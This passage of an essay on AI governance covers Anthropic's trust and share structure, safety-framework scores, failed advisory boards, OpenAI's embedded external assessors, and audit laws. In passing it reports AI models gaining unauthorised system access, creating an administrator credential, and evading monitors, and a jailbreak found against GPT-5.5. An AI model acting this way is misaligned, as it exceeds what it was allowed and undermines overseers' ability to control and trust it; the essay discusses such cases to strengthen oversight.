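In 2023, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. TIME reported in 2024 that the number would rise to two in July of that year and three in November, because Anthropic had raised enough money to trigger both increases. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four.

The trustees were slow to use these rights. They elected Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, followed in April. The trust's choices then made up a majority of the board, about 17 months after the trust was due to gain the right to elect one.

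That majority lasted until May 2026, when Kreps resigned. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to loops, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, the chief executive could break a tie. For at least four months, then, the trust had a majority of the seats, counting the empty one, but its directors could not have won a vote against the others.

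### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that took a year. Trustees now elect their own successors, for terms of one year, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists the members as of October 2026:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only original trustee still serving.
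- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who has advised the US government on defence and technology, joined in October.

The fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who would like a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid conflict with its managers, even though he owns no stock. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee, but the trust could remove this incentive by barring trustees from working for the company for a few years after they leave.

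Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, was one of the first trustees and left before joining the US government in 2024. He has made a career of AI safety research, which none of the current trustees has done. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looked like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

This would matter less if the trustees had chosen directors with that expertise, since the trustees' main job is to pick good people. But Hastings made his name in entertainment, Liddell in finance and government, and Narasimhan in medicine. Dario Amodei is an AI researcher, so he probably understands a new model much better than the directors who are supposed to question him about it.

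### From a trustee's concern to a changed decision

Suppose a trustee hears that Anthropic is about to release a model after only a few days of safety testing, and she wants the company to wait. Her concern has to get through several steps, and it could stop at any of them:

1. She has to learn about the problem in time. She can ask for the test plans, but only if she knows there is something to ask about, and she probably has another demanding job.
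2. She has to convince other trustees. Anthropic has said little about how they vote, and four trustees could split evenly.
3. The trustees can then advise the company's leaders to wait. The leaders may agree, and the release is postponed without a fight. They may also ignore the advice.
4. If they ignore it, the trustees can go to the directors they elected. Those directors have to use their own judgement and may think the testing was adequate. The trustees could replace them, but finding new directors could easily take longer than the release.
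5. The directors have to win a vote. If the other three all oppose a delay, every one of the trust's four directors must support it.
6. Managers have to obey the board. The directors can dismiss a chief executive who refuses, but his staff may side with him, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

The fifth step depends heavily on whether any of the other three directors votes with the trust's four. Suppose each of the trust's directors has an independent 80% chance of supporting the delay. If the other three all oppose it, the vote succeeds with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If one of those three supports it, the votes of any three of the trust's directors are enough, and the probability doubles to about 82%. If one of the trust's seats is empty and the other three directors all oppose the delay, the best possible result is a tie, which the chief executive would break under the rules in force before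 the listing.

Most of the trust's influence may come at the third step. Executives who know that the trustees can eventually replace most of the board have a reason to listen before anyone votes. This could work well and leave almost no public trace, but it depends on the executives believing that the trustees would take the later steps.

### The share classes and the Founder LLC

Anthropic prepared for its public offering by adding a second group with special voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of common stock:

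| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

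The single Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on most questions that go to stockholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Selling more shares to the public will not reduce that percentage. The founders can't use the share to elect or remove the trust's four directors, but together the founders and the trust choose the whole board.

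The founders who remain in the LLC decide how to use the Class F share by majority vote, with one vote each, according to Financial Express. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders, according to Popular AI. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, so this rule will probably matter more after one leaves. Six founders could split three to three, and ordinary investors could then decide the outcome. The founders would still have a large say because they hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, counting some stock options.

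The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes how the arrangement could end. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others cause to remove them. Once no more than two founders or their successors are left, the extra votes begin to expire. According to The Standard, the board will then split into three groups that face election in different years, making it harder for a hostile buyer to replace all the directors at once.

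Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from some requirements. Anthropic has used an exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominations committee. Only independent directors sit on its audit and compensation committees. The trustees make the final choice for the four board seats they fill, but her position could give management some influence over which candidates they hear about.

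The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Liddell and Narasimhan. The trust chose both, so neither owes his seat to the founders. But Narasimhan also runs one of the world's largest drug companies, and the committee has no majority if its two members disagree. Nobody has reported that it can halt releases, as OpenAI's committee can. It might still do a great deal by reading test results closely and taking problems to the full board.

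### The public offering

Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The shares closed at about $97 that day, valuing the company at $1.3 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

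Anthropic now has about $230 billion in cash and has indicated that it probably won't sell more stock for the foreseeable future, so new investors will have fewer chances to demand changes in return for funding. But it also plans to spend $900 billion on computing by 2045. If it needs fast-growing sales to pay for that, its managers may feel pressure to release models quickly, whether or not investors can vote. A falling share price could also upset employees who own stock, and the trust can't do much about that by choosing directors.

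### Whether anyone can overrule the trust

The oldest objection concerns a clause, which Anthropic disclosed in 2023, that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which is normally required. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that nobody can assess this clause without knowing how large the supermajority must be. If a few big investors such as Amazon and Google could form that supermajority, they might control the trust without using the clause, because the trustees would avoid provoking them for fear of losing their powers.

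In its defence, Anthropic said that the trust was an experiment and that few people get such a thing right the first time. It also said that the required supermajority would increase as the trust gained power. Both points are reasonable, and a trust that nobody could correct would be dangerous if its trustees turned out to be foolish or corrupt. But a supermajority could mean 67% or 95%, and the trust would be much harder to change at 95%.

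By October 2026, loops had found no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which requires the trust's consent to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares. That suggested the override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The certificate also refers to a separate voting agreement, unpublished at the time, which could conceivably limit how the trust votes.

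The prospectus seems to have changed who could overrule the trustees. According to thezvi, the founders can do it if the employees join them. This should reassure anyone who worried mainly about Amazon and Google. It is less reassuring if the trustees are trying to check the founders, who would need only their own staff's support to overrule them.

It is hard to guess how much protection the employees provide. Many own stock that could lose value if the trust forced a long delay. But Anthropic has attracted people who worry about AI risk, and some might refuse to help the founders remove a check on the company. The trustees would have a better chance if employees had already heard their reasons.

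### Directors' duties to stockholders

The directors the trust elects owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, as the other directors do, and not to the trust. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they may delay a profitable model for the sake of the company's public purpose, but the law doesn't require them to.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that this legal form gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He knew of no way for anyone to sue on behalf of the public if the directors neglected the mission. The trust was meant to provide the accountability that the law does not, because directors who want to keep their seats have a reason to care what the trustees think.

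The listing may also help a little, because Delaware law allows stockholders to sue a listed public benefit corporation over how it balances these interests if they own at least 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $97 a share, $2 million buys about 20,600 shares, so a charity or a group of worried citizens could buy enough to sue. They would probably lose, since courts give directors a lot of discretion, but a lawsuit might reveal how the board reached its decision.

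### Stability and the chief executive

In 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. This is still true, as NDTV Profit observed after reading the prospectus. However, the trust can elect directors who have that power.

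Anthropic presented this distance as an advantage. During the crisis at OpenAI, investors and customers kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. Dario Amodei said Anthropic's checks and balances made it much harder for such a thing to happen. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, said stability was a key aim because the founders did not want the company to fall apart. She still thought a similar crisis could happen there.

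There is a good safety argument for stability. If a company collapses, its researchers may take their knowledge to a less careful competitor. A slow process also gives trustees time to notice if they have misunderstood the evidence.

But Israel's assurance and the case for relying on the trust can't both be completely right. If the trust's directors could never dismiss Amodei over a serious disagreement about safety, he could overrule them whenever he cared enough, but if they could dismiss him, Anthropic could have a crisis like OpenAI's. In November 2023, the trust had the right to elect only one director in five, so Israel had good reason to give the assurance. Now that the trust can elect four of the seven, a dismissal is legally possible, and the trust's greater power makes the company correspondingly less stable.

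Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit directors, the trustees could give a warning by replacing a director while leaving the chief executive in place. This would be less likely to frighten staff and investors than suddenly dismissing the chief executive, but it would work only if the trustees had several months to spare.

### The founders' votes

According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the prospectus warns investors that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from those of other stockholders, and says the structure has no direct precedent among public companies. The founders mainly defend it by arguing that they know the mission best and need protection from investors who might prefer quick profits. They have pledged 80% of their personal stakes in Anthropic to charity. Seven people hold the Class F votes, so Dario Amodei needs at least three of the others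 to agree with him.

These are good answers to a worry about greed, but they don't address the possibility that all seven make the same honest mistake. They have worked together for years, left OpenAI for similar reasons and believe that a safe company has to stay among the leading AI developers. In the jury models, they resemble members who share a briefing more than seven independent judges. The trustees and their directors are the people most likely to notice such a mistake, which makes their lack of technical experience more worrying.

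Founders' shares can prevent investors from taking control of a company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compared Anthropic with the New York Times Company, where a family trust holds most of the shares that elect a majority of the board. In 2007, after a fund manager campaigned against this arrangement, investors withheld about 42% of their votes from the directors they were allowed to elect. The family kept control, and the fund manager sold his stake. This is evidence that a trust can protect a company's purpose from the stock market. But the family members were protecting their own newspaper from outsiders, so the case provides little evidence of whether disinterested trustees would stop a company's founders.

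### What the trustees are known to have done

The trustees have elected directors, and Anthropic has seated them. They have also chosen new trustees, including several who are well known and unlikely to be easily intimidated. The appointment process therefore works, at least when the company likes the people appointed. In a January announcement by Anthropic (2026), Shah said that directors such as Kreps and Hastings had strengthened the company's governance, though he chaired the trust and was judging its own choices. There are no reported cases of trustees removing a director, electing one over the founders' objections or getting a decision reversed.

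The best-known occasion for consulting the trust was the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards it will apply. Since the first version, in 2023, the board has been supposed to consult the trust before approving changes. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, so the company might continue if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

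If Anthropic followed its own rule, the trustees had a chance to comment, but their advice is not public. They may have agreed with the change, because one company's pause does little good if a less careful rival carries on. Or they may have objected and failed to persuade the board. At that time the trust had only three members and had chosen at most three of the six directors, so it couldn't have forced the board to keep the old promise.

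The trust has since had a larger part in reviewing risk. Trustees can ask for an outside review of one of the risk reports that Anthropic now writes about its models, they approve the reviewer, and they receive regular safety briefings. These rights address the first step in the chain, finding out that something is wrong. An outside reviewer with technical training could also make up for some of what the trustees don't know. If the trustees have asked for such a review, they haven't announced it.

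Anthropic has sometimes given up revenue for safety. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and its prospectus says it decided against making image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety. The founders could well have made these choices without a trust, since they cared about such risks before it existed. A test of the trust would need a case where the founders wanted to go ahead and the trustees, or the directors they chose, stopped them.

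In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned to work with the evaluation group METR on an independent review. Trustees could use this occasion to ask for the full results, find out when managers first knew of each incident, and compare the answers with what the board had heard. They could also ask the safety and risk committee which of its own questions might have revealed the problem earlier. They could do all this without removing anybody, and it would give them a much better basis for choosing who fills the empty seat on the board.

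## Ratings, advisory boards and outside assessors across the industry

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee are unusual, so those two companies may not represent the rest of the industry. Outsiders can compare more companies by reading their frontier safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describe how developers will manage catastrophic risks.

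### Scores for written commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, based their 65 criteria on practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave some criteria more weight than others. They gave each company a percentage on each criterion, with quotations from its framework and a reason for the score.

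Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each criterion. If one company had a risk officer but no auditors, and another had auditors but no risk officer, each might score 50% on those two criteria while the ceiling was 100%. Across all 65 criteria the ceiling was 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying what others had already promised.

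| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (reducing risks) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification (finding risks) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (measuring risks) | 17% | 39% |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest for governance. One explanation from Stelling and colleagues is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries but may still have to invent ways of measuring AI risks. For example, a developer can appoint a risk officer quickly, but may need new scientific research to find out how often a model would deceive its testers.

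Few companies had documented even the easier steps. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and three others (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many frameworks also left it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it. Most used phrases such as "may consider" even for actions as large as pausing development, which would make it hard for a director to show that managers had broken a promise.

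Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had listed in advance. The warnings before the Hugging Face attack partly concerned such a risk, since OpenAI's staff had not expected agents to turn a software service into a message board. A committee that asked only for results on the listed risks would probably not have heard about the message board.

These scores measure written commitments, not conduct. OpenAI, for instance, labelled Astra "critical" without having added the safeguards its framework called for. A company may also do more than it has written down. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring took some judgement. Their benchmark comes from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, so a company with a sound but different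 approach might score badly.

Scores also go out of date. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. About two months after the evaluation, Anthropic, the highest scorer, dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, though it did announce that it had rewritten its policy. Whenever managers revise a framework, an oversight body could ask for a list of such changes and the reasons for them.

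### An expert survey and a second set of grades

Despite the low scores, a 2023 survey suggests that people in the industry accept the standards. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Jonas Schuett and co-authors asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices that leading developers might adopt, and 51 (55%) replied. On average, respondents supported each of the 50 practices, and 98% agreed that companies should commission outside audits of their models. Respondents from AI companies agreed slightly more on average than the others.

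Even if all 41 people who didn't reply had opposed outside audits, about 54% of those invited would still have supported them. The response rate is therefore a smaller concern than the invitation list, which the researchers drew up themselves and may have favoured people who already worried about advanced AI. Respondents could also agree with the statement without facing the release delays that an audit can cause.

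The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, publishes the AI Safety Index, which covers more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains, one of which is governance and accountability. A panel of experts assigns letter grades based on the evidence. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received an overall C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D.

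Both ratings put Anthropic at or near the top, but the raters read many of the same public documents, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they had used separate evidence. A company that writes well about safety could do well in both.

### Why two advisory boards failed

A company can also set up an ethics board of outsiders to advise it. Schuett and colleagues divide the design of such a board into five choices: what it is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it has. Boards at Google and Axon failed because of different choices on this list.

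In March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members, including Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender rights and immigration, and another appointee withdrew. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

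Google could have avoided this dispute by choosing eight people nobody objected to. But those people might have agreed with each other too much to be useful, and the experiments on dissent suggest that sincere disagreement helps a group. The way Google set up the council may have been a bigger mistake than any one appointment. Google chose all the members, so staff had no part in the council and little reason to defend it. Google could also close the council whenever keeping it became embarrassing.

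A different legal structure would have made that harder. Schuett and colleagues explain that an external board can be a separate legal entity under contract with the company. Meta went further and put $130 million into a trust to fund its Oversight Board. An independent legal structure doesn't resolve objections to an unpopular member, but it can give a board time to do some work before the company reconsiders having one.

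Axon's board lasted much longer. In 2019, it advised the company not to put face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within days, Axon announced a plan to put Taser-equipped drones in schools. A majority of the board had recently advised against even a limited trial of such drones with police, and Axon hadn't consulted the board about using them in schools.

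The board's expertise did not help here because Axon did not have to ask for its opinion. Axon paused the drone project after most of the members resigned, so they could influence the company by resigning, but only once. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon's new advisory council gives feedback on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens", which seems a narrower job than the old board had.

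A right to be consulted would have solved part of the problem with little burden on the company. Axon could have promised not to announce any new weapon until the board had given its advice in writing, even if managers were free to ignore it. OpenAI's safety committee has a stronger right, because the company needs its approval for certain steps.

An advisory board may be more useful for hearing bad news than for making decisions. Schuett and colleagues suggest that it could serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, such as an engineer who finds a serious flaw in a model that her manager wants to release. She would have to know that the board had this role and trust it not to expose her. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it.

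### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google promised to create an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but never said who was on it. DeepMind later had an Institutional Review Committee, which Schuett and colleagues credit with a key role in deciding how to release AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. More recently, Google DeepMind has described two internal councils. One, chaired by its chief operating officer and its head of responsibility, reviews research and products. The other, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with the risks of very advanced AI.

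People who run a laboratory can understand a model much better than Google's external council could have, but they work for the same chief executive as the people whose projects they review. The councils may improve Google DeepMind's decisions a good deal but do little to prevent its leaders from having sole control.

Meta's Oversight Board has outside members, its own money and binding power, but only over content. Meta has shown that it can set up a fairly independent body, but so far it has done so only for posts, not for the training of models. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, gave up that status in 2024, and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. All three companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, so each has promised to have an independent board committee oversee the controls on its AI models.

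### From testing at release to working inside the company

Outside experts have tested some frontier models since GPT-4, when OpenAI began supporting independent evaluations before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The testers usually get a short time with a nearly finished model, and the company decides how to respond to their findings.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how little outside testing can settle. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and within six hours found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's refusals on many kinds of request. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that they worked. But the institute couldn't properly check the final version, and OpenAI released the model.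 The safeguards may well have been good enough, but Transformer objected that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word and that no company was required to act on its testers' findings.

Testing a finished model also comes too late to catch harm during training or internal use, which is when the attack on Hugging Face happened. Earlier in the year, the evaluation group METR had assessed companies instead of single models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR needed their approval to publish any of that information.

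After the attack, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team that stayed for months could read more of the records itself and learn which questions to ask.

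On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with some access to its internal systems. Anthropic's assessors would have the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would also bring in assessors with "employee-like access".

### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on November 16. Three of them, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, evaluate AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, which means working out what is happening inside a model from its calculations.

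| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against the people controlling them, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's own tests may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
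| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models as they train | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, distinguishes between confirming a company's own tests and applying independent methods in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Transluce mostly confirms companies' tests, while METR mostly applies independent methods. Both are useful because a company's tests may be badly designed, and even well-designed tests may miss something nobody thought to test for.

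Apollo will look at four claims, which thezvi quotes: that training did not encourage models to subvert the controls on them, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of suspicious reasoning in the records is weak evidence that it behaved well. Astra had already evaded OpenAI's monitors in some tests when told to, so Apollo might do best to begin with the fourth claim.

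METR's access includes samples of the records from the training run. Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a sample. Suppose a model did something seriously wrong in one record out of every 10,000. If an assessor read 1,000 records at random, the chance of seeing at least one example would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The assessor would have to read about 30,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding an example, or about 60,000 if the AI agents doing the reading missed half the examples. An engineer who remembered that the agents being assessed had behaved strangely on a particular day could save most of that work, so it matters whom the assessors can talk to.

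### What the assessors can see and whom they can ask

Transluce has published the most complete terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, along with their raw chains of thought, some unpublished tests, many records from earlier runs and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

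OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looked bad for the company. That promise is valuable, but Apollo may have trouble telling whether OpenAI has kept it, because some information, such as a list of flaws in a monitoring system, could be both embarrassing and a security risk.

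Apollo's staff can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand, and they can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Most employees who have information about training will probably be easy to add to the list. The rule is a much greater obstacle for someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning, because OpenAI would learn the employee's identity before Apollo heard the concern.

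### What the assessors can publish

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Before publishing this, Apollo has to find independent evidence, such as a log, or get OpenAI to formally confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the report's conclusions. thezvi also quotes a term that lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

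There are good reasons for some of this. Employees can be mistaken, and a detailed account of how to evade a monitor could help someone evade it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe what is missing an essential part of the arrangement, and that right is a real protection. A reader who learns that OpenAI refused to confirm five statements will know how much to trust the rest of the report, but not whether those statements were true.

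More worryingly, Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One such model created a new administrator credential in an OpenAI test this summer. The company's most capable models are also internal before their release, so the public will learn least about the systems that may be most dangerous at the time.

OpenAI's safety committee will learn more than the public because Transluce will give it the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee if OpenAI's managers don't resolve them. This could help with the committee's main weakness in the Hugging Face case, a lack of information. Its part-time directors would get a technical account from people who had read the original records and didn't work for management. The directors could make the arrangement more valuable by also asking the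 other three assessors for unredacted reports.

### Criticism and OpenAI's reply

These terms are much narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, found a footnote in which OpenAI admitted that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that outside evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

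Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees can point out an outsider's blind spots. Slack messages might be even better evidence in some cases, because staff wrote them before they knew anyone would investigate.

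OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers shortly before the announcement, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that Altman's promise had been an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to quietly walk back. Another, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why they had to, given Altman's pledge. According to thezvi, nobody had a good answer.

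All three have a personal dispute with OpenAI, and outsiders can't tell whether it had good reason to dismiss them. But other employees now know that people who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs over sharing information, so even someone on the approved list may say as little as possible.

OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. She has a point, because few companies let outsiders read a model's raw reasoning or test unfinished versions of it. thezvi welcomed the assessments and thought the assessors were well chosen, but objected that none of the four would check whether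 OpenAI followed its own safety rules.

He also thought Goodfire's work looked like a contract to help OpenAI, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Helping a developer understand its models may do more for safety than writing a critical report about them, but a board should not count that help as an independent check.

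By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, was saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If OpenAI keeps to that scope, Apollo will have little basis for a conclusion about how models behave in everyday use inside the company. Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work has at least let the public learn of the disagreement before the reports come out. Otherwise, people might have taken a report that found nothing as evidence that OpenAI's models were safe.

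### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic made its promise first, but it is unclear how far the company has kept it. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first company to act on the idea. However, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reported that Anthropic had given METR's researchers the same level of access as employees. Both reports could be partly right if METR had this access only for a single project.

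Anthropic's planned review with METR can explain what went wrong when its models broke into other organisations' systems, but an assessor already working inside the company might notice the next problem in time to prevent it. Anthropic could clarify what its assessors are allowed to do by publishing their terms in as much detail as Transluce has published OpenAI's, including whether they can read internal messages and speak to any employee they choose.

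### Duties that come from outside

Companies chose most of these arrangements themselves and can change them. The White House accord adds a voluntary promise to the government about external auditors and board committees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four assessments as supporting its commitments under the accord.

The assessments cover only part of what the accord expects of an auditor. An auditor would want to know, for example, whether staff pause a training run when nobody can explain an alarm within the time allowed. METR may examine OpenAI's monitors in a second assessment, but the two have not yet agreed on its scope. OpenAI will probably need a separate auditor who can examine what staff do as well as what models do.

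Who chooses the auditor also matters. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of false accounting. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 by making a committee of independent directors at each listed company responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the company's auditor. Under the accord's timetable, the AI companies might hire their auditors a month before their new committees first met. Unless a company already has a suitable committee, its managers may therefore choose the person who will check their work. The new committee could correct this by reviewing the choice at its first meeting and taking over the power to dismiss the auditor.

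In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest developers to have annual independent audits. SB 53, which he signed the following year, relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe how they govern internal use of their models and whether they involve outside assessors. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

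The European Union also relies on frameworks. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. These criteria matter because a law that only punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that writes "we will pause" takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we may consider pausing". Public ratings encourage firm commitments by giving them higher scores, but a low score harms only a company's reputation. An audit requirement would be harder to avoid through careful wording if the law specified what the auditor had to check.

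## Proposals and simulations of shared control by companies or states

Under shared control, several companies or states would have to agree before a new model could be trained or released, whereas audits and disclosure laws leave that decision to each company. Nobody has run a frontier AI project this way, so the evidence comes from older technologies, proposals, and games and stories in which people imagine how it would go.

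The plans differ in who sits on the deciding body, how it votes, which steps need its consent, and what happens to a member that refuses to comply.

### Atomic energy in 1946

In early 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this wouldn't last. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on international control. It relied on a group of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was one of the consultants.

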